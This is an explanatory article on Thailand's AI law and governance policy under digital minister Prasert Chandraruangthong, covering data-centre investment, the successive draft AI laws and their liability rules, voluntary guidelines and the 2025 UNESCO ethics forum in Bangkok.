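# Prasert Chandraruangthong and Thailand's AI law and governance policy, 2023–2025

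## Prasert's office and his drive for AI investment

Prasert Chandraruangthong was Thailand's Minister of Digital Economy and Society from 1 September 2023 to 19 September 2025. During his term, the ministry courted data centre builders, resumed work on an AI law, issued voluntary guidelines, hosted a UNESCO forum on AI ethics and fought online fraud that increasingly involved AI.

Prasert (Thais go by their given names) has spent his career in one political camp. He belonged to Thai Rak Thai, the party of former prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra, from 2001 to 2007, then to its successors, People's Power and, since 2008, Pheu Thai. He was deputy transport minister under Yingluck Shinawatra from October 2012 to June 2013. A decade later, Prime Minister Srettha Thavisin made him digital minister. Srettha's successor, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, kept him in the post and also made him a deputy prime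 minister on 3 September 2024. He stayed on under two acting prime ministers until 19 September 2025, when Chaichanok Chidchob took over the ministry. Since 30 March 2026 he has been education minister in the government of Anutin Charnvirakul.

### Who decides on AI in Thailand

The digital ministry has always shared AI policy with the Ministry of Higher Education, Science, Research and Innovation (the science ministry), and the two wrote the national AI strategy together, according to UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). The science ministry has the researchers, chiefly at the National Electronics and Computer Technology Center (NECTEC), while agencies under the digital ministry write the rules. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA) drafts the AI law and writes guidelines for organisations. The Office of the National Digital Economy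 and Society Commission (ONDE) wrote an early set of AI ethics guidelines and a 2022 draft decree on AI businesses.

The National AI Committee sits above both ministries. The prime minister chairs it, and the ministries' top civil servants act as its secretaries.

Foreign investment goes through a different body, the Board of Investment, which grants tax privileges to companies that want to build in Thailand. During Prasert's tenure, the finance minister, Pichai Chunhavajira, chaired the board meetings that approved the big data-centre projects. Prasert could promote Thailand to Google, but he could not grant the tax exemption himself.

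### A committee founded more than once

Sources disagree about when the National AI Committee began. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins dates it to August 2022, a month after the cabinet approved the strategy, and places it under the National Digital Economy and Society Committee, the government's senior board on digital policy. *Prime Minister chairs the first meeting of National AI Committee*, from the science ministry's research agency, NSTDA, records a first meeting on 8 December 2022, chaired by the then prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha. The Nation's *Thailand establishes National AI Committee to boost competitiveness* (2025) reports that the government approved "the establishment" of a National AI Committee in April 2025, with Paetongtarn as chair and Prasert as vice-chairman. The Nation's *Thai Government Approves Major Digital Strategy* (2025) reports that the digital board, with Prasert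 presiding, established the committee that August.

The changes seem to have been mostly in personnel. In August 2025 the board gave the committee three goals: local talent and innovation, economic competitiveness, and help with social and environmental problems. The 2022 strategy has nearly the same three objectives. The committee had also already met. A week before its "establishment" was reported, w.media's *Thailand approves US$770 million to drive AI adoption* (2025) described a meeting at which Prasert presided and members approved a budget plan. Most likely, a new government reappointed an existing body and the press mistook this for the creation of a new one.

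UNESCO found that the government had no mechanism for the evaluation that the strategy called for before each new phase, and published only an annual report of achievements. It also found that private companies had too few seats. The four members that The Nation named in April 2025 as examples of the new line-up were all public bodies.

The missing evaluation mattered because the strategy's second phase began four months into Prasert's term. The first phase, from 2022 to 2023, covered government services, food and farming, and health. The second runs from 2024 to 2027 and extends the strategy to the rest of the ten chosen sectors.

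### The regional hub

Prasert's goal for this second phase was to make Thailand the AI hub of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). According to The Nation, he said in April 2025 that AI was central to the future and that Thailand needed a clear plan for developing it. He wanted a Thai large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) and more data sharing between sectors, and he promised to attract the major technology firms. Paetongtarn made an economic argument. According to Pattaya Mail's *Thai PM chairs first National AI Strategy Committee meeting*, she told the committee that after ten years of slow growth, AI was "a turning point we can no longer afford to postpone".

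By June, with the UNESCO forum approaching, Prasert was putting ethics first. "Thailand is not developing AI to compete without conscience," he said in a statement on the country's AI goals published by Thailand's National Security Council (2025). This message is compatible with his drive for investment, though the investment drive was supported by firmer figures.

The plan included cloud computing for both the state and business. Prayut's committee had already approved a central platform for AI services on the government's shared cloud. Prasert added the goal of making every public agency fully digital by 2026. He also promised support for cloud systems, data centres and clusters of AI chips, so that Thai companies could use the technology at an affordable price.

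### The data-centre commitments

Approval from the Board of Investment entitles a project to tax privileges, but it does not mean that anyone has spent the money. Much reporting on Thai data centres does not clearly distinguish approved investment from actual spending.

Amazon's cloud division announced the largest of the early American plans, US$5 billion over 15 years, before Google announced its own, Setboonsarng (2025) reported for Reuters. Microsoft said it would open its first regional data centre in Thailand, but Setboonsarng gave no sum for it.

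Google announced on 30 September 2024 that it would invest US$1 billion in sites in Bangkok and the industrial province of Chonburi, and said the investment would support 14,000 jobs, according to Fortune's *Google will invest $1 billion in Thailand to build new infrastructure* (2024). That November, the Thailand Board of Investment (2024) approved 32.8 billion baht for the Chonburi data centre, which Google's subsidiary Quartz Computing is to build. Bangkok Post's *BoI okays B66.9bn digital outlay* reported that commercial operation would start in early 2027. At the same meeting, the board approved a centre of about 28 billion baht, also in Chonburi, for a subsidiary of the Chinese operator GDS. Thai PBS World's *BOI endorses two data centre projects worth 60 billion baht* reported that it would open in 2026.

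On 29 January 2025 the Thailand Board of Investment approved a project worth 126.8 billion baht (roughly US$3.7 billion) for TikTok to host data for its affiliates, with operations to begin in 2026. The board's *Thailand BOI Approves Investments Worth A Total of US$5 Billion* (2025) also lists a Thai project approved that day, a 3.25 billion baht AI cloud service by Siam AI, about a fortieth the size of TikTok's.

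The value of investment applications rose fast. UNESCO put applications for data-centre and cloud projects at 240 billion baht in 2024. The Nation's *BOI approves THB 96bn data centre investments for digital hub status* (2026) counted 36 data-centre applications worth 728 billion baht in 2025, when Prasert held office until September. Figures for approvals vary. In Xinhua's *Thailand pushes to fast-track digital infrastructure projects* (2026), a government spokesperson cited Board of Investment data showing 27 approved projects worth 618 billion baht in 2025 and seven more worth 97 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Data Center Investments under Thailand’s Updated Incentive Criteria* (2026) puts approvals at 746 billion for 2025 alone. The spokesperson's figure is safer because it includes a project count and is attributed to the board.

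How much of this had been built by 2026 is harder to establish. Thailand had 42 data centres in February of that year, with 3,400 megawatts of computing load and about 750 billion baht of investment, according to The Straits Times' *Thailand sets new rules for data centres as applications surge* (2026). But 750 billion baht is close to the value of a single year's applications, most of them for centres that could not have been finished by then, so the 42 probably include largely unbuilt projects. The same article reports a US$24.61 billion investment by TikTok in 2026, but Construction World's *Thailand Approves $29 Billion Investment Push* describes it as a proposal that the board approved under Pichai's successor, Ekniti Nitithanprapas. Of the projects from Prasert's term with a published opening date, those of GDS and TikTok were due in 2026 and Google's in 2027.

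### Rules after the rush

Prasert's successors inherited the investment boom and its side effects. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI boom drives 80% surge in Thailand investment bids* that foreign investors applied to invest US$40.6 billion in Thailand in the first half of 2026, 80 per cent more than a year earlier, with AI and data centres making up three quarters of the total. Residents and officials had begun to worry about power, water and safety. A complaint in Bangkok then revealed that developers could obtain permits for data centres as if they were warehouses, according to *Thailand halts 49 data centres, more than it has running* (Stan, 2026).

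Officials had asked the developers of the 49 projects to consider a voluntary pause, according to EconoTimes' *AFP Reports Thailand Asked Developers to Pause 49 Data Center Projects* (2026), so "halts" was too strong a word. The Nation's *Thailand pauses 166 data centre projects to rewrite rules* (2026) gives a higher count of 166 projects. On 27 October 2026 a new data-centre committee announced minimum standards for location, land use, fuel storage and water, and divided data centres into seven tiers by power demand. Existing centres will have a year to comply, and the committee expects to take new applications again in early 2027.

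In *Thailand's Data Centre Rush*, Durongkaveroj and Jatusripitak (2026) blame the scramble on the government's habit of attracting investment first and regulating later. They point out that data centres employ few people once built, and that much of the domestic gain has gone to established Thai groups that own industrial land or power plants. TikTok alone accounted for more than half the value of applications between 2024 and March 2026. They also doubt that new licences will solve the problem, because the licences give vetoes to officials who may lack the expertise to use them well, and investors can go to Malaysia instead.

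Their criticism only partly applies to Prasert. He promoted the policy, but the Board of Investment set the terms and did not tighten them until late 2025, after he had left office. Operators must now fill at least half of their management and specialist posts with Thais within three years, and must complete work such as training or support for local suppliers before they claim the corporate tax exemption. The board also set efficiency standards for power and water use. None of these conditions applied when the board approved the Google and TikTok projects of 2024 and early 2025.

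### Ten million users and 500 billion baht

Prasert announced his best-known targets on 1 May 2025, after a meeting of the National AI Committee. Thailand was to have at least 10 million trained AI users within two years, along with 90,000 professionals and 50,000 developers. Paetongtarn repeated the numbers on 25 June at the UNESCO forum in Bangkok, so some accounts date them to June.

Prasert's targets were much higher than the strategy's original goals. NECTEC's *The Cabinet approved the (Draft) Thailand National AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists "more than 30,000 AI talents" within six years, and the committee's first meeting in December 2022 approved a plan to train 13,500 people a year, including workers who needed only basic skills. Prasert's target for professionals and developers alone was 140,000. His target of 10 million users means little until someone defines what a person must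 learn to count as a user. The two-year period for meeting the targets ends in May 2027.

The government's headline figure of about 500 billion baht was a forecast, and much of the money was to come from outside the government. In The Nation's *Thailand outlines ambitious AI strategy to become regional hub* (2025), Prasert said investment was "expected to be no less than 500 billion baht" and would come from public and private sources, Thai and foreign. Thailand's Public Relations Department's *Government Aims to Develop Thailand into AI Regional Hub* also calls the sum an expectation. Eight weeks after Prasert's statement, Paetongtarn spoke at the forum of more than US$15.4 billion, about 502 billion baht, which The Nation's *Thailand unveils AI ethics centre, pledges major investment at UNESCO forum* (2025) describes as "committed" to core infrastructure. If private data centres count towards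 the total, those approved in 2025 exceeded 500 billion baht on their own, without any government money.

The state's own share was far smaller. At the forum Paetongtarn gave a figure of US$61 million for an open-source AI platform and a national data centre. The US$150 million she cited for key industries was the impact the government was aiming for, not planned spending. In August 2025 the committee, with Prasert presiding, approved a plan to spend 25 billion baht in the fiscal years 2026 and 2027, a twentieth of the 500 billion. ThaiBiz Taiwan's *Thailand approves THB25bn plan to accelerate AI leadership* (2025) breaks down about half of it: 6 billion for skills, 5 billion for centres of excellence in fields such as health, farming and tourism, and 2 billion for a national data bank. The Thai fiscal year begins in October, so Prasert had left the ministry before any of this money could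 be spent.

### The handover

At the time of the forum in June 2025, a cabinet reshuffle was already being discussed. Prasert said it would not interrupt the AI plan, and that the government would keep developing people and infrastructure and assessing the country's readiness. The government had less than three months left, but he was right about data centres, as the approvals of 2026 show.

Four days after Prasert lost office, three industry associations asked Chaichanok to put national AI policy and Thai-owned technology first, collect more tax on digital services, fight online scams and help Thai firms sell abroad online (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025, *New DES minister urged to prioritise AI*). Djitt Laowatana, who chairs the Thai Chamber of Commerce's committee on robotics and AI, said Thailand had less than five years to adapt. He called the creation of the National AI Committee a crucial step,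 but said the committee had met only twice and had no list of top priorities. He also wanted the government to budget for training Thais to build their own AI platforms, so that the country would not depend solely on foreign ones.

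## The draft AI law, from the inherited bills to the 2026 draft act

Two agencies in the digital ministry had each drafted an AI law by the time Prasert took over. ONDE wanted to regulate businesses that used AI, while ETDA mainly wanted to help them. Neither draft became law. ETDA combined the two in an outline, which it published under Prasert in May 2025, and then published a full bill under Chaichanok in July 2026. The biggest change from the outline to the bill is in who pays when an AI system causes harm.

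### ONDE's decree and ETDA's promotion act

ONDE put its draft royal decree out for public comment in October 2022. A royal decree is secondary legislation that the cabinet issues under an existing act, in this case the Electronic Transactions Act of 2001, so parliament would not have had to vote on the draft. The draft followed the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, in setting stricter rules for riskier systems. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Key Concerns and Provisions in Thailand's Draft AI Regulation* (2023) lists four kinds of system that the decree would have banned: those that influence people through subliminal techniques, those that score people on their social behaviour, those that draw on sensitive details such as age or disability, and those that identify people in public places in real time from biometric data such as faces.

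High-risk systems, those that could do serious harm, would have stayed legal but carried extra duties. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow's *Thailand: Update on proposals for AI regulations* gives AI in critical infrastructure, medical devices and self-driving vehicles as examples. The companies supplying these systems might have had to register, and operating without registration could have been a crime. For chatbots and deepfakes (audio, images or video that AI makes or alters to imitate a real person), the main duty would have been openness with users. Foreign suppliers would have needed a representative in Thailand even if they charged nothing. AI supervised by the central bank or the securities regulator would have been exempt if the supervisor's own rules were at least as strict.

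ETDA's draft act to promote AI innovation followed in early 2023, with a revised version mid-year. Registration under this act was a way to get help, such as advice from an "AI Clinic", whereas ONDE's decree made it a condition of doing business. ETDA also proposed standard contract terms, data sharing between the state and business, and a sandbox, a controlled setting in which companies could test systems with a regulator's guidance. In *Navigating Thailand's AI Law* (2025), Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat describe a compensation fund for cases in which nobody could establish who was responsible for the damage. Under the act, regulators could also have listed systems for strict supervision, and ETDA could have ordered companies to correct a poor service.

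Critics called the two drafts too broad and too burdensome, according to Global Law Experts (2025). ONDE's definition of AI, for example, included machine learning but also statistical methods, search and optimisation, which ordinary software has used for decades. Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat of the Thailand Development Research Institute warned that very strict rules might hold back Thai developers and leave the country more dependent on foreign systems that could comply.

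### The two-year lull

Work on the law then stopped for about two years. When it resumed, ETDA explained that the earlier drafts followed the EU's model and that Thailand's law and technology had since changed, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025). These are good reasons to revise a draft, but they hardly explain a two-year delay. More likely, work stopped because nobody had chosen between the two texts. As late as March 2025, Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat wrote that the government had made no final decision.

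At its first meeting, in 2022, the National AI Committee had resolved that the state should support the creation of AI and that lawmakers should proceed carefully and not obstruct development, according to the Thai version of the same article. This favoured ETDA's approach but did not lead to a bill. In January 2024 the House of Representatives set up its own committee to study how to regulate and promote AI, chaired by Siam Hattasongkroh, an MP from Prasert's party.

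Paetongtarn revived the project in early 2025 by announcing that the government was preparing Thailand's first AI law. She said its main purpose was "strengthening businesses and the economy". The Bangkok Post editorial *AI has potential, but care needed* objected that she had left out consumers. It asked whether the law would override personal data protection and why doctors had no voice on the proposed AI promotion committee. It also called for several public hearings before the law took effect, and ETDA has since held two hearings.

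### The 2025 draft principles

ETDA presented its draft principles, an outline of a future act, on 2 May 2025. It took comments until 9 June, though the database Digital Policy Alert lists the closing date as 23 June. AustCham Thailand's *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025), a republished Tilleke & Gibbins text, sets out the contents of the draft principles.

The act would have left it to each sector's regulator to list the banned and high-risk AI in its field, with a central agency covering whatever no regulator supervised. ETDA argued that a sector's own regulator understands its risks best. The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance* reports that 80 organisations, including Google and Microsoft, sent comments. They generally supported the balance between banning harmful uses and promoting innovation, but some doubted that the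 sector regulators were ready. Touchapon Kraisingkorn of the software company Amity wanted objective criteria for the lists, such as the number of users and the possible damage.

Once a regulator had listed a system as high-risk, both its provider (the company that develops or supplies it) and its deployer (the organisation that uses it in its work) would have had duties. The provider would have had to manage risks along the lines of an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, report serious incidents and, if based abroad, appoint a legal representative in Thailand. The deployer would have had to ensure human oversight, keep logs, check the quality of input data, and tell people when the system might affect their rights or interests.

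Failing to meet the risk-management standard would not in itself have broken the law. But if harm followed, the provider could be liable for a wrongful act, and a court could use the standard to judge whether the provider had taken enough care. Deployers could also be liable if they used a system with less care than a professional should. This approach eased the burden on companies, but victims would have had to show that someone had been careless.

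The outline treated AI as a tool, so a person or company would always be responsible for what a system did and could not use its unpredictability as a defence. Contracts and official decisions would not lose their legal effect just because AI had made them. The one exception was for unforeseeable errors. For example, a shop would not be bound by an absurd order from its purchasing software if the shop could not have foreseen the order and the seller knew or could have known that it was an error.

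People affected by AI were to have the right to know that someone was using it on them, to get an explanation of its decision and to contest the result. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Thailand's draft AI law* (2025) presents these rights as firm requirements, but AustCham Thailand describes them as still under consideration and says they might apply only to high-risk AI.

To help developers, ETDA proposed a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of online material used to train AI. Rights holders could still exclude their work from commercial use. In the sandbox, companies could reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the project served the public interest. Those acting in good faith would not be penalized for harm during a trial but would still have to compensate victims. Critics quoted in *Thailand's draft AI rules are 'too broad' and raise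 privacy concerns* (Tun-atiruj, 2025) also complained that the draft had no safeguards for medium-risk AI.

ETDA proposed that its own AI Governance Center (AIGC), which advises organisations on using AI responsibly, oversee the law, rather than a new regulator. The central agency and the sector regulators could together order a company to stop supplying or using banned or high-risk AI. If the company refused, they could order an online platform to remove the service, or ask the digital ministry to have internet providers block it. Officials could enter premises and seize products containing banned AI.

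### Who spoke for the draft

Officials made the published case for the principles. Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior adviser at ETDA, argued in Leesa-nguansuk (2025), *An intelligent approach to AI governance*, that Thailand had so far relied on guidelines and now needed a law to deal with AI's effects. The ministry's permanent secretary, Wisit Wisitsora-at, addressed the worry about burdens on business. "We do not want this law to set up a barrier," he said in The Phuket News' *New AI law wins government support* (2025). He said the aim was to draw Thais into AI and that the principles were not meant to hurt the investment climate.

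Prasert's published remarks from that month are much more general. His statement on ethical AI before the UNESCO forum, which Thailand's National Security Council published, does not mention the bill, although the consultation had just taken place. As minister he was responsible for ETDA's work, but the detailed arguments on record came from Sak and Wisit.

ETDA planned to take the draft to the cabinet by the end of July 2025 but missed that date. On 10 September, Norton Rose Fulbright wrote that the agency was still revising the principles and might hold another hearing, and that the work would likely run until late 2025. Prasert was out of office by 19 September.

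### The 2026 draft act

The next hearing came in July 2026, with a formal consultation from 9 July to 14 August. *Governance Meets Reality* (Tanaset, 2026) reports that the government's digital board, which the digital minister chairs, reviewed the bill's core structure on 29 June. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) dates the draft's release to 2 July, while Santirongyuth, Anurukwongkul and colleagues (2026) at Baker McKenzie date it to 9 July. The text was evidently available by 2 July, when Tilleke & Gibbins published a detailed summary.

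This time the drafters put some prohibitions in the act itself. Tilleke & Gibbins names two: AI that manipulates people through subliminal techniques, and AI that causes unfair discrimination on a broad scale by processing irrelevant data. A national AI committee could add others. ONDE's 2022 ban on identifying people in public in real time is not among the named prohibitions.

The cabinet, not the sector regulators, would decide by royal decree what counts as high-risk among systems that affect national security, health, the environment, energy, telecommunications, transport or public utilities. A further decree could require companies to notify the regulator, register or obtain a licence before using certain systems, reviving an idea from ONDE's draft.

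Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026) objects that too much still depends on these later rules. Companies cannot tell from the bill what precautions would be adequate or how officials would check them, and the firm says the bill does not clearly designate a single regulator. ETDA's 2025 argument for delegation, that specialists know their sectors best, is weaker now that the cabinet would draw up the list. A decree is easier to update than an act, but until the cabinet issues one, a hospital or power company cannot know which duties it will have.

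Accounts differ on who would be in charge. Tanaset describes a new National AI Committee with legal powers, while Digital Policy Alert records that the act would designate the existing committee. Both could be right if the act gives statutory powers to the body that Prasert used to help run. Tanaset also writes that ETDA could suspend or block a system. Tilleke & Gibbins gives a more detailed account, in which the regulator could order a company to fix inadequate safeguards but would need the minister's approval and then a court order to suspend a service or recall a product. Blocking a system that a provider refused to fix would also require a court order. Companies would therefore have more protection against a hasty shutdown than under the 2025 principles, which let regulators issue stop orders themselves.

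The bill is much harsher on liability. It makes those responsible jointly liable for damage even if they did not act deliberately or carelessly, a rule called strict liability. Tilleke & Gibbins lists only three defences: an event beyond anyone's control, the victim's own conduct, and compliance with an official order. Wisit's assurance that the law would not be a barrier referred to the 2025 text, which did not include strict liability.

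The bill divides the duty to label AI-generated content, which was already in the 2025 principles, among three groups. Developers of systems that generate or alter images, audio or video must embed marks that software can read. People who use AI content to impersonate someone, or who publish it on certain subjects, including elections, national security, investments, and food or drugs, must disclose its origin. Platforms must verify and label AI content, give users a way to report it, and prepare a yearly summary. Touchapon had suggested starting with voluntary labels to spare companies an undue burden.

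The committee could also require companies to process data inside Thailand for AI services of national importance, and could dictate contract terms to suppliers of government agencies and critical infrastructure. Tilleke & Gibbins warns that this creates uncertainty for cloud services and may force companies to invest in Thai facilities. According to Tanaset, public bodies would have their own duties, including ethical impact assessments and a public register of government AI systems.

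Fines would range from 1 million to 5 million baht, roughly US$30,000 to US$150,000. These are small sums for a large foreign company, and the threat of damages or a court-ordered suspension would probably matter more. Companies would have 180 days after publication to prepare for the rules on risk control, supervision and serious incidents, but the core rules on launching AI products would apply immediately.

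### A hospital patient under both texts

Suppose a foreign company supplies a Thai hospital with AI that reads scans. The system misses a tumour, the doctor relies on its result, and the patient's treatment starts too late.

Under the 2025 principles, much would depend on whether the health regulator had put the AI system on its high-risk list. If it had, the company would already have had to appoint a Thai representative and adopt a risk management system. The hospital would have had to assign someone to supervise the AI, keep logs and tell the patient if using the AI might affect his interests. After the injury, the company would have to report a serious incident, and the hospital would have to help investigators.

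The patient could then claim compensation, but only if someone was at fault. The company's failure to follow the standard for testing its system could support his claim. If the company had followed the standard and the hospital had used the system with proper professional care, he might recover nothing. Neither the company nor the hospital could defend itself merely by calling the error unpredictable. The patient might also have a right to an explanation, if ETDA kept that right in the final text.

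Under the 2026 draft act, the foreign company would again need a representative or coordinator in Thailand. For some systems, that person would need full authority to act for the company, with no limit on liability. If a royal decree listed diagnostic AI as high-risk, the hospital would have to follow the company's instructions, assign capable staff to supervise the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital were state-owned, the committee could also set terms for its contract with the company.

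The patient would have to show that the AI had caused his injury, but not that anyone had been careless. Showing this would be difficult, because he would have to prove that an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome. The company and the hospital would presumably both be liable, and joint liability normally lets a victim claim the whole sum from either. Good testing would not protect the company, since it is not one of the three defences. Tilleke & Gibbins describes the rule as covering AI-related damage in general, so the patient's claim may not depend on the high-risk list. To stop other hospitals from using the system, the regulator would first have to order the company to correct it or go to court with the minister's approval.

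### Is a new law needed?

Pachara Naripthaphan, a board member of Thailand's securities regulator, argued in September 2026 that the country need not hurry into a strict law like the EU's. In Post Today's *พชร เสนอ 4 ทางกำกับ AI* (2026), he recommends using existing laws against immediate problems such as voice-cloning scams and hiring discrimination, and studying the effects of a new law before drafting one. He prefers Singapore's practical guidelines. He also warns that a wide definition of AI would cover harmless systems and a narrow one would miss dangerous ones.

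Sak had partly answered this the previous year, when he argued that existing law can itself be the obstacle, because the transport ministry's regulations make no provision for self-driving vehicles. Netipatalachoochote (2025), in *Developing Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, points out that human rights law also leaves unclear what companies and governments must each do about AI. But ETDA accepted in 2025 that most of its measures to support innovation needed no new act. The case for a statute is therefore strongest on liability, where the bill places its heaviest demands on business, and on the power to stop a dangerous system.

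### Where the bill stands

Chaichanok promoted "trusted AI" in a video speech to a Huawei conference on 23 July, while the consultation was open. He said Thailand was setting up a national sandbox for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Thailand urges global tech partners to help build "trusted AI" hub* (2026). Two weeks after the consultation closed, The Active, a news site run by the broadcaster Thai PBS, reported from a human rights assembly in Bangkok on plans to advance the bill as a way to assess risks and settle who is responsible.

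ETDA must now review the comments, consult other agencies and revise the text before the ministry can ask the cabinet to approve it in principle. The bill then goes through the ordinary legislative process. There is good evidence that the cabinet had not approved it by 20 October 2026. That day ministers reviewed 39 bills they had already approved, according to Bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ 'ร่างกฎหมาย' 39 ฉบับ* (2026). A newly approved bill would normally go first to the Council of State, the government's legal drafting office. The AI bill is not among the five that the newspaper lists at that stage, which cover disability, a university, cannabis, start-ups and accommodation.

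On 18 November Post Today still described the AI bill as a draft that ETDA was pushing. Rajah & Tann Asia estimated in July that the law could take six to 24 months to come into force. The shorter estimate would mean January 2027, which no longer looks achievable.

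## AI guidelines, the UNESCO forum and ASEAN cooperation

Thailand had no AI statute in force during Prasert's term and relied throughout on general laws and voluntary guidelines. Sak Segkhoonthod, the ETDA adviser who argued in 2025 that the country needed a law, had earlier defended waiting. He said in Bangkok Post's *Ins and outs of AI governance* that the technology was changing so fast that overregulation could disrupt the market, and that a law might come "in the next few years". Until then, people harmed by AI could turn to existing laws on personal data, intellectual property and computer crime.

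The cabinet had approved ONDE's ethics guideline in 2021. It set out six principles, including fairness, reliability and transparency. The guideline was never widely used, as Thailand acknowledges in *AI Governance Guideline for Executives* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. ETDA set up AIGC in 2022, and the centre's first guideline turned the principles into steps managers could follow.

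### The guideline for executives

Prasert later cited the AI Governance Guideline for Executives as a recent Thai achievement. DataGuidance (2023) reported that ETDA was already promoting it on 28 August 2023, four days before he took office. The guideline is written for the heads of organisations, and ETDA's *Thailand's AI Governance Guideline for Executive* (2023) summarises it in English.

An organisation begins by setting up an AI governance council, though it may use an existing ethics board instead. The council includes a senior executive with the authority to commit resources and people from the legal, technical and business teams. Outside experts can join if needed. The council assigns responsibilities, and staff receive training.

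Managers then look for tasks where AI would add value, rank them by importance and readiness, plan the data they will need and build a prototype. They also assess risks such as cyberattacks, poor data and discrimination. They decide how much control people should keep based on how serious the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically step in. A doctor who uses AI only for advice still makes every decision. On a production line, AI may inspect goods by itself while a worker can stop it. A system that recommends products to shoppers may run without human intervention.

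The council oversees the system from launch until retirement. Users should know that they are dealing with AI, what its limits are and, where possible, how to switch it off. They also need a way to report errors. AIGC supplies forms for assessing an organisation's readiness, planning an AI project and rating its risks.

### The guideline for generative AI

Prasert launched the second guideline himself. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued DE and ETDA Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organisations* dates it to 30 October 2024. In Bangkok Post's *DES Ministry unveils latest GenAI guidelines*, he called it a step towards balancing the use of generative AI against its risks, and said organisations needed a plan that took long-term effects into account. Sak, Rojana Lamlert (the head of AIGC) and four colleagues wrote the guideline.

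AIGC's *Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations* (2024) is for executives and staff in the public and private sectors. It keeps the structure of the executives' guideline and adds advice on AI that produces text, images, code and other content. After choosing a task, an organisation decides whether to buy a ready-made tool, adapt an existing model with its own data or build a model from scratch. It then checks the project against 12 risks, which AIGC took from the American standards agency NIST. The risks include false answers, leaks of personal data, copyright infringement and help with making weapons. AIGC offers nine countermeasures, such as human oversight, stricter data management and checks on outside suppliers. The organisation should test the system before and during use, and keep improving it with feedback from users.

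In one worked example, a chatbot that answers employees' questions about pay and benefits describes benefits that do not exist and gives one employee's personal details to another. AIGC recommends adding a button for reporting bad answers, having the chatbot look up information in reliable documents, and restricting access to sensitive records. In another example, a bank uses AI to write credit-card advertisements. Its marketing staff must check the text before it reaches customers, because the AI may misstate the terms of an offer or imitate someone else's protected work.

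AIGC states that an organisation breaks no law by ignoring the guideline or following only part of it. It describes its advice as a broad framework that each organisation must supplement with its own analysis. That flexibility suits a small company, but an employee whose details the chatbot disclosed could not enforce the guideline and would have to rely on the data protection act.

### How far the guidelines reached

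ETDA and Mahidol University piloted the executives' guideline in medicine. OpenGov Asia's *Thailand's AI Governance Transformation* (2023) reports that AIGC also planned to bring together more than 33 partners from health, finance and government to discuss how to apply it. ETDA lists the insurer Thai Life and the industrial group SCG among the organisations that AIGC has advised or trained. According to *AI Governance Center* (2025), another Thai entry in the OECD database, the centre's courses and other knowledge-sharing reached over 20,000 participants in 2024.

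These figures count people reached, which is a poor measure of whether organisations changed their practices. At the 2024 launch, Prasert quoted a survey in which 17.8 per cent of respondents used AI, up from 15.2 per cent a year earlier, and another 73.3 per cent were considering it. Bangkok Post called the respondents "people", but its later article attributes the 73.3 per cent to a survey of organisations by ETDA and the science ministry's research agency, NSTDA. The survey shows strong demand for AI, and therefore a large potential audience for AIGC, but it does not show how many organisations followed AIGC's advice.

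Bangkok Post reported before the UNESCO forum that all government agencies would have to follow Thailand's AI standards from 2025. That requirement evidently never took effect as described, since ETDA's chief executive, Chaichana Mitrpant, was still seeking approval in mid-2026 to turn the "voluntary guideline" into a mandatory framework for state agencies that use AI, according to GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies*. ETDA meanwhile planned to keep producing guidance, with up to 50 guidelines or tools, according to a Bangkok Post article carried by Magzter.

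### Hosting the UNESCO forum

The 3rd UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI took place in Bangkok from 24 to 27 June 2025, the first in the series held in the Asia-Pacific region. Thailand's digital, science and education ministries organised it with UNESCO to help governments apply UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a set of principles and policy proposals that member states adopted in 2021.

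Thailand wanted the forum to establish it as a leader in AI governance. ETDA's release *Thailand, Led by DPM Prasert, to Showcase Leadership* presents Prasert as the principal host and quotes him as saying Thailand was "ready to advance as a leader in AI ethics alongside the global community". He also wanted to show visitors the plans for the AI Governance Practice Center (AIGPC), a new regional training and research centre under ETDA. ETDA also hoped that delegates' visits to heritage sites would bring money to local areas.

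Attendance figures for the forum differ. ETDA's *H.E. Prime Minister Paetongtarn Positions Thailand as Regional Leader in Ethical AI* (2025) reports leaders and experts from 104 countries. ASPBAE, an adult-education association that took part, reports over 1,200 participants from 88 countries, including more than 35 ministers. ETDA published its figure on the forum's second day, so the agency may have counted registrations.

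Paetongtarn's opening keynote on 25 June included the investment figures discussed earlier. She wanted AI to reach more people who could benefit from it, such as farmers managing water and doctors trying to detect disease early. She called for clear regulation, better tools for verifying content and wider digital literacy to counter misinformation and deepfakes. She also said AI should support workers rather than replace them, which would require retraining.

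Prasert spoke mainly about AIGPC. According to The Nation, he said it would train people, share policy approaches and help tackle deepfakes and automated scams. He did not explain how, and a training centre can do little against criminals except prepare the officials and companies that deal with them. He also set an ambitious goal for a country whose own AI law was then an outline, saying that through openness, self-assessment and continuous learning, "Thailand can serve as a model for ...".

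At the forum, UNESCO launched a global network of AI supervisory authorities, developed with national regulators such as the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure, and another network for civil society and academia. Paetongtarn and UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, agreed to make AIGPC a regional partner for implementing the Recommendation. Paetongtarn also announced that Thailand was developing a tool to track how well member states were implementing it.

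### What the readiness assessment found

Prasert cited Thailand's use of UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology as evidence of its commitment. The methodology assesses how prepared a government is to apply the Recommendation. Azoulay said at the forum that more than 70 countries were using it, including seven of ASEAN's ten members, according to The Nation's *UNESCO chief praises Thailand as cultural hub embracing ethical AI balance* (2025).

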